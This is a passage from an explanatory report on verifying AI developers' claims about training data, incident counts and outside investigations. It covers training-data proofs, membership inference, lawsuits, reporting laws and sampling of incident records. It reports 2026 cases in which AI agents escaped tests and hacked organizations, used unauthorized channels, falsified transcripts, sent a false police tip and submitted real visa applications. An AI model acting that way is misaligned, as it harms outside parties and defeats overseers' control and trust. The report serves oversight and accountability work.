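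AB 2013 names no agency to check the summaries and sets no penalty of its own. xAI sued to block it days before it took effect, arguing that it would expose trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge declined to suspend it. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) criticizes the California and EU laws for leaving the practices and reasoning behind datasets hidden.

### Two kinds of claim

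Suppose Larkfield states that it trained its model on a licensed news archive and did not train it on pirated novels. To test the first claim, an auditor can ask for the archive and look for evidence that Larkfield used it. The second claim covers everything Larkfield used, so the auditor could disprove it by finding one pirated novel, but could confirm it only by knowing that the dataset Larkfield handed over was complete. Baker and colleagues draw the same distinction for computing power, between checking the declared uses of chips and ruling out undeclared uses.

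### Replaying the training

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, introduced the idea of a proof of training data, a procedure by which a developer can convince someone else of what data produced a model. It extends re-execution, the method for checking reports of compute:

1. Larkfield commits to its data, the order in which it will use them, and the random seed that sets the model's starting values. It can't later search for a seed that makes a false account work.
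2. After training, it gives the auditor a transcript containing the data, the program, the settings and the saved snapshots, or checkpoints.
3. The auditor repeats some randomly chosen segments.
4. The auditor also tests whether each checkpoint shows signs of the data that Larkfield says it had just used.

The last step works because a model temporarily predicts text better just after training on it. Researchers measure prediction error as "loss", so the auditor can calculate:

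memorization = average loss on similar unused text − loss on the declared text

Suppose the loss on unused text is 2.50. If the loss on a batch of news articles falls from 2.50 before the model trains on them to 2.42 just after, memorization has risen from 0 to 0.08. If Larkfield listed the articles but never used them, memorization should not jump like this. This test takes much less computation than repeating the training, so the auditor can apply it to many more segments.

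In experiments, these checks detected many kinds of false transcripts, including every attack then known against earlier methods of proving that a developer had trained a model. They can detect when a developer lists respectable sources it never used, replaces large parts of its data, or invents checkpoints.

Small additions are harder to catch. If Larkfield mixed a few pirated novels into billions of documents, the memorization test wouldn't find them, because it covers only the text on Larkfield's list. Repeating a segment that contained one of the novels would give a slightly different result, but the auditor might attribute the difference to rounding. The proof also can't show where a file came from. If Larkfield declared the novels but labeled them "licensed", every step would succeed. If Larkfield used another model, trained on the novels, to write synthetic stories, the transcript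 would contain only the stories.

Two 2023 papers examine how much the allowance for rounding matters. In *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, Zhifeng Kong, Amrita Roy Chowdhury and Kamalika Chaudhuri showed that a developer could deny using a particular item by producing a false transcript without it. The transcript replaces the batches containing the item with others that change the model in almost the same way. Baluta and colleagues replied in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* that such forgeries match the real checkpoints only approximately. They proved that no other batch could have produced exactly the checkpoints they tested, and found that small errors grew into noticeable differences as training continued.

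An auditor who can repeat training exactly is therefore in a much stronger position. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh repeated training exactly across three types of Nvidia chip, although their largest model had only 117 million parameters. The auditor would detect even a single added novel if they sampled the segment containing it. If the novel affected only one of 10,000 segments, a sample of 60 would have a 0.6% chance of including it.

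### Asking the model

An author who can't get a transcript can still look for signs in the finished model's behavior that it trained on a particular text. This is called membership inference. The simplest tests check whether the model predicts the text unusually well.

These tests have performed poorly on large language models, which are often trained on each text only once or a few times among trillions of tokens. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) found that the tests barely beat random guessing in most settings. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes et al., 2025) tried a method that takes much more computation, training many comparison models with and without the texts in question. In realistic conditions, the method ranked a text from the training data above one from outside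 it less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

If the scores follow bell curves, a test that achieves 70% and wrongly flags 1% of unused texts would correctly flag only about 6% of the used ones. Suppose 10,000 novelists each test one book:

| Books Larkfield used | Correct flags | False flags |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | About 280 | 50 |
| 100 | About 6 | 99 |
| None | 0 | 100 |

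A flag is fairly good evidence in the first case and almost worthless in the second, and a novelist doesn't know which case applies.

The 1% figure is hard to establish. To measure how often a test wrongly flags unused books, researchers need books that are just like the used ones but that the model never saw. Many studies instead compared older texts with ones published after the model's training ended. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), Das, Zhang and Tramèr showed that simple methods could tell such groups apart better than the published tests did, using clues like dates and without using the model. In a follow-up paper with Gautam Kamath, *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024), they argued that such tests can't provide sound proof, because nobody can observe how the same model would have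 behaved without the disputed text.

Pooling many texts makes it easier to tell whether a model was trained on them. In *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), Maini and colleagues combined weak signals from many documents and distinguished collections used in training from unused ones, with no false positives. To apply this method, a publisher would need comparable text that was certainly not used in training, such as unpublished drafts.

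A model's ability to reproduce long passages is much better evidence of what it was trained on. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper et al., 2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce 50-token excerpts at least half the time. The figure for Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* was 0.13%. This evidence is easiest to get for famous books, but their text is also the hardest to trace to a particular source because quotations and full copies appear all over the web.

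### Planting a marker

An author can avoid having to find comparable texts by writing a set of them and planting one. Suppose Nadia, a novelist, writes 1,000 random sentences, picks one by lottery, hides it on the web page where she publishes her stories, and keeps the other 999 private. Later, she ranks all 1,000 by how well Larkfield's model predicts them. If the model never trained on her page, the published sentence is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so it has a 1% chance of reaching the top ten. This figure doesn't depend on any assumption about how the model works.

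Larkfield might accuse the rights holder of choosing the winning sentence after seeing the results. To be able to answer this, she needs to record a hash of the full list and her choice in a tamper-evident log before she publishes the page.

The difficulty is getting the model to memorize the marker. Meeus and colleagues (*Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, 2024) planted sentences in books and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them. They could not detect medium-length sentences even when these were repeated 100 times. They could detect 100-token sequences repeated 1,000 times, but their test ranked a planted sequence above an unused one only 75% of the time. Wei, Wang and Jia (*Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, 2024) could detect random strings in the training data of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, if the strings appeared at least 90 times.

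Developers routinely remove duplicated text, which would delete many of these copies. Testers also need the probabilities the model assigns to words, which many commercial services don't show. Markers can't help with books already in circulation. A successful test shows that Nadia's page reached the model, but the page may have come through Common Crawl or a pirated copy instead of Larkfield's own crawler.

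### What the Meta lawsuit revealed

In 2023, Kadrey and other authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Meta's paper on the first Llama had listed Books3, a collection of almost 200,000 pirated books, as a source of training data. Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 mentioned only "a variety of data sources".

In US lawsuits, each side has to give the other relevant documents, a process called discovery. In one case, documents that the court unsealed in January 2025 showed that Meta had downloaded books from Library Genesis, a large pirate library. Employees had discussed the legal risk, and according to one memo, the team had approval to use the library after raising the matter with "MZ", apparently Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Judge Vince Chhabria wrote in his June 2025 ruling that Meta had first looked into licensing books from publishers.

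Testing the model would probably not have revealed this. According to the ruling, Llama produced no more than 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books, even when given prompts designed to extract the text. The internal messages were better evidence because employees wrote them while doing the work, before they had much reason to tailor them to a lawsuit. The messages still came from Meta's own files, but Meta could no longer choose which ones outsiders saw.

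Chhabria ruled for Meta on the main claim, largely because the authors had presented too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. The case had taken about 18 months to reveal the source. Authors can start this process only if they can afford a lawsuit and have some reason to suspect their work was used. The Court of Justice of the EU is considering a Hungarian publisher's case against Google over its Gemini chatbot. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), an adviser to the court found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on articles from the publisher, Like Company, and therefore concluded that the questions about training were hypothetical and inadmissible. The adviser accepted that the court could consider the chatbot's use of the articles to answer questions, which users can observe.

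A similar case against Anthropic, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, produced a more detailed record. Judge William Alsup's June 2025 order found that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, including at least five million from Library Genesis. Alsup held that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works. The New York Times reported that, as part of the settlement, Anthropic said it had not used pirated works to build the models it released. The list of downloads can't confirm or disprove that, because it doesn't show which books the company trained on.

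### Can rights holders check their own entries?

The Anthropic settlement included a searchable list of works, so an author could look up a title and file a claim. This is like a voter finding her ballot on a public list, except that the voter can check the entry because she knows whom she chose. The owner of a domain can likewise recognize a certificate they didn't request. Nadia couldn't check a list of Larkfield's training data this way, because she doesn't know whether Larkfield trained on her novel.

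She does know whether she gave permission, so if Larkfield lists her novel as licensed and she never signed a license, she can expose the false entry, as Google did with Symantec's certificates. If the novel isn't listed, she can't tell whether Larkfield didn't train on it or just didn't list it. Website owners are in a slightly better position, because their servers record visits from crawlers. Those records can show that a crawler copied a page, but not that a developer trained on it, and a crawler can hide its identity.

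Rights holders could also combine their results. In the example with 10,000 novelists, about 330 flags would be strong evidence that Larkfield had used many of the books, since only 100 would be expected if it had used none. Everyone would have to report, including those who found nothing. They would also need a reliable estimate of the rate of false flags, which planted markers can provide.

For any of this to work, people have to be able to find their own material in the summary, which they can't do if it lists only categories such as "region-specific portals". At a minimum, the summary would need to name every domain and the exact version of every public dataset. For books, music and images, it would need a searchable index of individual works, with the source of each copy and the permission the developer says it had.

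Larkfield could offer such an index without publishing its whole dataset. It could hash each document, sort the hashes and put them in a Merkle tree. When Nadia asks about her novel, Larkfield would either prove that the novel's hash is in the tree or show her two neighboring entries, one below her hash and one above it. If someone has checked that the whole tree is sorted, those two entries prove that her exact file isn't in it. Changing a single comma would change the hash, so a practical index would also have to match passages and near-copies.

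Larkfield would still decide what went into the tree. But if a lawsuit later revealed that its files contained the novel, a signed "no" to a specific question would be much harder to explain away than a vague category. The Commission's voluntary system for answering questions about domains could work this way if developers had to answer, sign their replies and log them.

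## Counts of AI incidents

Nadia, the novelist, can at least ask whether Larkfield trained on a particular book, but someone reading a company's incident count doesn't know what to ask about. If Larkfield logs ten incidents and describes all ten truthfully, readers can't tell from the log whether its staff missed an eleventh or decided not to count it.

This makes an incident count the hardest of the three reports to check. Larkfield's chips could perform only a limited number of operations in 200 days, so an auditor can subtract the declared work from that limit and ask about the rest. Its training data was a fixed set of files. Incidents have no upper limit or inventory, and an auditor has nothing like a polling place's sign-in list to compare the count with.

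### From event to statistic

Before an incident appears in a public count, someone has to notice it and decide that it meets the definition, the company has to report it, and an agency has to publish it. Suppose Larkfield's agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, cause 40 incidents in a year that a fully informed regulator would want to count.

| Step | Incidents left | Why the others dropped out |
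|---|---|---|
| Happened | 40 | |
| Noticed | 24 | No alarm went off and no victim complained |
| Classified as an incident | 12 | Staff decided that they didn't meet the definition |
| Reported | 10 | Lawyers held two back during an internal investigation |
| Published | 10 | None, but the agency added them to other companies' reports |

The ten reports are all true but cover only a quarter of the incidents. If Larkfield improves its monitoring and notices 36 of the next year's 40 incidents, it will report 15, provided everything else stays the same. Its count will rise by 50% even though its agents behave no worse, and a rival that hardly monitors its agents will look safer than Larkfield.

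Booth (2026) wrote in TIME in January that reports of AI incidents had risen 50% year over year. The rise could be due to more incidents, better monitoring, or more press coverage.

California's yearly report will leave out names, so a company hacked by an AI agent won't be able to tell whether the total includes its own case.

### Definitions and deadlines

AI incidents still had no agreed definition in July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). That paper counts as incidents both events that caused harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but didn't. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, calls an event an incident only if it led to harm, and a "hazard" if it could plausibly lead to harm.

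State laws in the US are much narrower. California's SB 53 recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (its parameters), and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. The act defines such risks as ones that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.
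- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Tests designed to provoke such behavior don't count.

Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, compare the reporting rules in three states and the EU:

| Law | What developers must report | Deadline |
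|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Essentially the same | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Essentially the same | 72 hours |
| EU, AI Act | Serious incidents, such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property | "Without undue delay" |

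The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives more exact deadlines. They range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

The US has no general federal requirement to disclose dangerous AI behavior. A company may have no clear duty to disclose alarming behavior in a test if there was no data breach, consumer harm or effect on investors (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*).

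In October 2026, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance with a much broader definition. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's controls. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but generally not if an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving. The guidance also asks companies to keep tamper-resistant logs, so that evidence of an incident would still be available once someone knew to look for it.

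The 15-day reporting deadline in California's SB 53 starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its agents poorly gets more time. In July 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. If the event had qualified under SB 53, Anthropic would probably have met the deadline, even though the police did not know for more than two months that an AI model had sent the tip.

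### How the 2026 incidents became known

| Incident | How it became known | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI disclosed it and notified the EU | OpenAI went public the same month |
| An OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI emailed the government | A month after OpenAI discovered it |
| Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test | Google told the public after the Wall Street Journal asked about it | Nearly two months |
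| An Anthropic model submitted 20 visa applications to the US State Department | Anthropic told the government and the public | Public in October, about five months after the first submissions |

OpenAI sent its email about the Medicare portal to a general public inbox. It later apologized and said it should have shared its early findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. If the breach had met the definition of a critical safety incident, a month's delay would have been too long under any of the three state laws.

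The visa applications came from a test in which the model was supposed to fill out a practice form. When that form didn't load, the model found the real one on a State Department website and submitted it. It did this in May and August. The applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, states that the public had learned of recent incidents only from independent researchers, AI companies, companies that agents had breached, and government evaluators. None of these incidents became public through mandatory reports.

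Some incidents came to light only because companies went back and looked for them. Matias and Zhang (2026) note in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after the Hugging Face intrusion, AI developers quickly identified similar incidents that were previously undiscovered or undisclosed. A count made in June 2026 would have left out these incidents even if every company had honestly reported everything it knew.

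The number of incidents in the table also depends on what counts as one incident. There are four if each row counts as one, six if each affected organization counts separately, and 25 if every intrusion and every visa application counts. Two agencies could therefore agree on all the facts and publish very different totals.

### How California and the EU responded

Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to California officials, the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the reporting standard in California, New York or Illinois, so California's official count of breakouts could correctly be zero.

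In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the act to models still in training or testing. It proposed covering conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). That would probably include the Hugging Face intrusion, but probably not the visa applications or the false police tip, because the models used public forms or channels in those cases. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

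OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face intrusion, but it may not have had to. The intrusion caused no death, injury or disruption of critical infrastructure, so it arguably wasn't a "serious incident" under the AI Act. The European Commission has said that the term includes cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding.

The AI Office also looked into Anthropic, whose Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites a Euronews report. The Commission wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected any organizations in the EU.

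In early December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" so far and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The outcome may depend on the AI Act's exemption for research. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Legal experts have questioned whether the act applies to them, since both happened during tests. If it doesn't, developers could legally leave similar incidents out of their reports to the EU.

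### Looking for incidents in company filings

Companies listed on US stock exchanges have to tell investors about important problems, so their filings could be another record of AI incidents. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) tested this in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*. They started with 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on media reports, and could match 307 of them to 21 listed companies. More than half of the 307 involved Alphabet or Meta.

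For each incident, the researchers searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the following 12 months and recorded the most specific disclosure they found.

| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
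| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

A later review moved one case from the second row to the first, which brought the number of specific disclosures to five. The researchers also read all the relevant filings for 40 incidents, without relying on keyword searches, and found no missed disclosures.

The general language covered both the technology involved and the type of harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. For example, a company whose self-driving car had hit someone might warn investors that AI could produce biased results. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk in their filings rose from 4% in 2020 to more than 43% in 2024, although many of the mentions were generic.

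The few incidents that companies disclosed tended to involve large financial losses or legal action. Zillow reported a financial effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported one of about $478 million from Cruise, its self-driving car business.

These results show that investors can't use these filings to count AI incidents, but they don't show that companies broke the law. Securities law requires companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and many of the 307 incidents were probably too small to matter to a company the size of Alphabet.

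The 307 incidents also include only those that journalists noticed and that Chincholikar and Chawla could match to a listed company. The researchers excluded 243 incidents involving private companies. They saved a hash of the database so that others could confirm which version they had used, but nobody knows how many incidents are missing from it.

### Estimating what every list missed

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate how many incidents are missing from two incomplete lists. Biologists developed it to count animals, such as fish. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then catch more and see what share have marks.

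Suppose a regulator has 40 incidents from AI developers and 25 from victims, and ten appear on both lists. The victims' list includes ten of the developers' 40, or 25%. If victims reported the same share of all incidents, their 25 reports are 25% of the total, which must be 100:

estimated total = first list × second list ÷ incidents on both = 40 × 25 ÷ 10 = 100

The two lists contain 55 different incidents, so about 45 are missing from both. Because the lists share only ten incidents, chance alone could easily make the estimate wrong by 35 in either direction.

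The method assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Suppose there were 200 incidents and the press covered only half. Two databases that rely on press reports might list 40 and 25 of the 100 publicized incidents, with ten on both. The formula would then estimate a total of 100 incidents, which leaves out the 100 that the press did not cover.

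The AI Incident Database and the monitor that OECD (2026) describes both rely on media reports. The OECD's monitor has added around 330 reports a month, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, but press reports, however numerous, would not reveal an incident that both the press and the developer missed.

If the two lists tend to include different kinds of incident, the estimate will be too high instead. One might cover break-ins while the other covers bad medical advice. The table shows how much the result depends on the overlap when the lists contain 40 and 25 incidents:

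| Incidents on both lists | Different incidents listed | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 200 |
| 10 | 55 | 100 |
| 20 | 45 | 50 |

Developers' and victims' reports would be more independent of each other than two press databases are, but not completely independent. If OpenAI tells a company that an agent has hacked it, the company may file its own report, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. With three or more lists, statisticians can estimate some of this dependence, but they still can't detect incidents that had no chance of appearing on any list.

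The regulator also has to recognize when two reports describe the same event. If it fails to match two of the ten shared incidents, the estimate rises from 100 to 125. The regulator therefore needs dates, names and technical details for each incident. Outsiders won't be able to do the calculation from California's combined yearly totals.

Researchers have used this method to estimate how many workplace injuries go unreported. The US government's annual survey relies on employers' own injury records. In *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness Is Missed by the Current National Surveillance System?*, Rosenman and colleagues (2006) matched the survey's Michigan cases with workers' compensation claims and other records from 1999 to 2001. The survey had missed 61% of the cases they could identify. When they used capture-recapture to estimate the cases missing from every source, the figure rose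 to as much as 68%.

Michigan's employers had long been legally required to record injuries, and an injured worker usually knows about the injury. The definition of an AI incident is less settled, and an incident may have no human witness, so there is little reason to expect developers' counts to be more complete than those employers' counts.

### Victims and whistleblowers

An organization that an AI agent has hacked can report the incident even if the developer doesn't, much as a domain's owner can expose a false certificate. In August 2026, Hugging Face's chief executive called for laws requiring AI companies to disclose such hacks.

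Victims may not know that AI was involved, though. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in July but apparently didn't learn where it came from until Anthropic told them. GovAI therefore recommends more reliable ways to trace an action to a particular agent. For example, an agent could identify its operator whenever it connects to another organization's computers. This would help with accidents, but an agent trying to avoid detection might not identify itself.

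Employees may know about incidents that have no outside victim, or that managers decided not to count. However, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for SB 53's protections. An engineer who happens to see an incident report may not have the same protection as a colleague whose job is to manage safety risks.

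Rewards could give employees a stronger reason to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. SB 53 offers no such reward, and even 30% of its maximum penalty of $1 million would be $300,000. Despite a reward of that size, an employee who would lose $3 million in company shares if fired might reasonably keep quiet if she saw more than a 10% chance of being fired.

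Larger fines would allow larger rewards. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual sales would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in sales, and a 10% reward would be $60 million. But rewards this large could lead an employee to wait for a small violation to become a serious one, or to go to a regulator before giving the company a chance to fix the problem. Rewards also wouldn't help uncover an incident that no employee has noticed.

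### Sampling the agents' activity records

A regulator could look for unnoticed incidents by having reviewers read a random sample of the records agents leave as they work. Suppose Larkfield's agents complete a million tasks in a year and 200 of those tasks involve an incident. If reviewers read the records of 1,000 random tasks, they have only about an 18% chance of finding an incident. They would need to read the records of about 15,000 tasks to have a 95% chance.

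Reviewers have a much better chance of finding incidents if they concentrate on risky tasks. Suppose the agents contacted computers outside Larkfield in only 10,000 tasks, and all 200 incidents were among them. A random sample of 150 of those tasks would give reviewers a 95% chance of finding at least one incident.

Reviewers can also use a larger sample to estimate the total number of incidents. If they read 1,000 of the 10,000 records and find 20 incidents, they can estimate that there were about 200, with a likely range of roughly 120 to 300. If Larkfield had reported ten, this estimate would be strong evidence that its count was far too low. The estimate doesn't depend on Larkfield's judgment about what qualifies as an incident, because the reviewers apply the definition themselves.

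Incident records have to contain enough detail to show what happened. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that companies keep logs of agents' activity, system documentation, and information about the tools the agents used. An agent's written reasoning and browser history can be especially useful, but they may contain private information, so public incident databases usually don't include them.

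As with re-execution, Larkfield would have to log its records before anyone draws the sample, and the reviewers would need outside evidence, such as network records, that the list of tasks is complete. An agent's own account of its actions isn't enough. Matias and Zhang warn that the way developers train some models gives them an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that there is no reliable way to prevent this.

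Some records are also outside the developer's control. Gemini hacked the three companies during a test at an outside lab. Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own computers, so the developer may never see what it does. Matias and Zhang therefore want incident reporting to include companies that deploy AI models as well as those that build them.

### Near misses and safe harbors

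GovAI recommends requiring developers to report near misses as well as incidents. For example, an agent might find a way out of its test environment but fail to break into anything. The federal guidance defines a control near miss as an event that fell short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Near misses could reveal a weakness before it causes harm, and there are probably more of them than incidents to learn from.

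Near misses are even harder to count than incidents, since someone has to judge what could have happened. A company that reports 200 near misses may have careless AI agents, or its staff may just be careful about noticing and reporting them. American pilots and air traffic controllers can report safety problems confidentially to a system that NASA runs, and NASA warns that the number of reports can't show how common a problem is. The reports are still useful for finding out what goes wrong.

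Stricter duties could also make companies less candid. Hoefer points out that a good incident report may describe which safeguards failed and what engineers knew at the time, which would help someone suing the company as much as someone trying to prevent the next incident. Engineers might write less down, and lawyers might interpret the definition of an incident as narrowly as they can. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's RAISE Act already gives some companies and people a reason to avoid reporting.

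Suppose Larkfield discovers that its agent has copied another company's files, and the victim hasn't noticed. Reporting this would cost Larkfield $20 million in legal claims. If it keeps quiet and someone finds out, it will pay the same $20 million plus a $1 million penalty for failing to report. As with the bonds that challengers post on blockchain oracles, its best choice depends on the odds. Reporting is cheaper on average only if:

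chance of exposure > cost of reporting ÷ (legal claims + penalty)

This comes to 20 ÷ 21, or about 95%. A larger penalty for not reporting gives developers more reason to report, and so does a safe harbor, a rule that limits the legal consequences for those who report.

| Rule | Reporting is cheaper if the chance of exposure is above |
|---|---|
| $1 million penalty, no safe harbor | 95% |
| $1 million penalty, and a safe harbor halves the cost of reporting | 48% |
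| $100 million penalty, no safe harbor | 17% |
| $100 million penalty, and a safe harbor halves the cost of reporting | 8% |

GovAI would address the problem of candor by testing safe harbors for early, candid reports alongside the stricter duties. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* likewise proposes protecting companies from liability for taking part in a reporting system. GovAI would also require companies to preserve certain data, and would have independent investigators examine the most serious incidents and near misses. OpenAI has already allowed two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion, but it did so voluntarily.

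The limits could follow those in aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration generally doesn't penalize a pilot for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days, though crimes and accidents aren't covered. A similar rule for AI could protect a company that promptly reported an agent's escape, but not one that had ignored earlier warnings or hidden the victim's losses. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether victims could still sue, since without that right they might go uncompensated so that companies would report more openly.

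A safe harbor would mainly help with incidents that a company knows about but is reluctant to report. It would give the company no reason to look harder for others, and could reward it for not looking if the reporting deadline starts only when it discovers an incident. Lawmakers could reduce that incentive by requiring companies to monitor their agents and denying the safe harbor to those that don't.

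## Outside auditors and investigators

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what had happened and publish their own account. Illinois will require large AI developers to hire independent auditors every year. Reports like these could supply the evidence that a log lacks, but a report doesn't necessarily contain that evidence just because an outsider wrote it. Suppose Larkfield gives a consultant its compute report and a folder of supporting documents, and she repeats the figure of 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in her own report. Like the result of the log check, her report would be the same whether the figure was true or false.

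Her report is better evidence than Larkfield's if a false figure would probably have led her to write something different. Four conditions make that more likely:

- She sees the original evidence, such as the chips' own records, instead of a summary that Larkfield wrote.
- She chooses what to examine. Otherwise, Larkfield can show her the original training run and leave out the reinforcement learning.
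- She is free to publish what she finds, so readers can assume that she would have mentioned any serious problem.
- Neither her fee nor her future work depends on the result.

### Six days at OpenAI

Three researchers from Redwood Research and METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in July and August 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms of their visits in unusual detail.

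| Condition | What the investigators had | What limited them |
|---|---|---|
| Original evidence | About 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, over 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged, and talks with nine OpenAI researchers | They couldn't run the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves |
| Choice of what to examine | They could ask for more data, and OpenAI often provided it | OpenAI set the dates, and the agreement covered only seven questions |
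| Freedom to publish | They could describe the terms and say whether important information was missing | OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public |
| Financial independence | They took no payment | They used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models |

The transcripts dated from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all were from July 7 or later. OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May, and that they kept breaking into OpenAI's systems after July 13. The investigators couldn't cover those events. They also couldn't examine how training had produced the behavior, or whether OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes were adequate.

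The investigators tested whether the transcripts were complete. OpenAI had at first given them about 285, which it had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators drew 100 random messages from the agents' main message board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent in the set. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

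For the third visit, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts found by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators already had some of these transcripts. This time, they traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents in the collection. If those agents had written only 95% of the messages, the chance of tracing at least 99 would have been about 4%.

The messages gave the investigators a second list to compare with the first, a check that an incident count usually lacks. But both lists came from OpenAI. It copied the messages on July 20, and by then the agents had enough access to delete some of them. The investigators thought it unlikely that the agents had done this but couldn't rule it out. The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, and a tamper-evident log would have preserved those false entries.

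The transcripts were so long that the investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They saw no sign that it was lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

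Even with these limits, the investigation changed the public account of the agents' goal. In July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* had described that goal as stealing the answers to a test. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the investigators told Fortune the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI published its own report on the same day, but Forlini noted that it left out the instructions the company had given the agents.

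### Would the investigators be invited back?

Online commenters objected to the investigation's narrow scope, its redactions and its use of one of the involved models to analyze the evidence. Some also argued that a group isn't independent if it depends on OpenAI's goodwill for its next investigation.

Wijk and colleagues partly concede this last point. They write that METR's work relies on good relationships with companies, and that they were aware their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. This affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions and point out that OpenAI twice invited them back to fill gaps they had identified. They also say they couldn't have covered so much material in the time without AI.

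Future access seems a bigger problem than money in this case. The free credits paid for the analysis itself, and they were worth less than 1% of the roughly $71 million in funding commitments METR announced that August. But if METR lost access to a company's internal records, another donor couldn't replace it.

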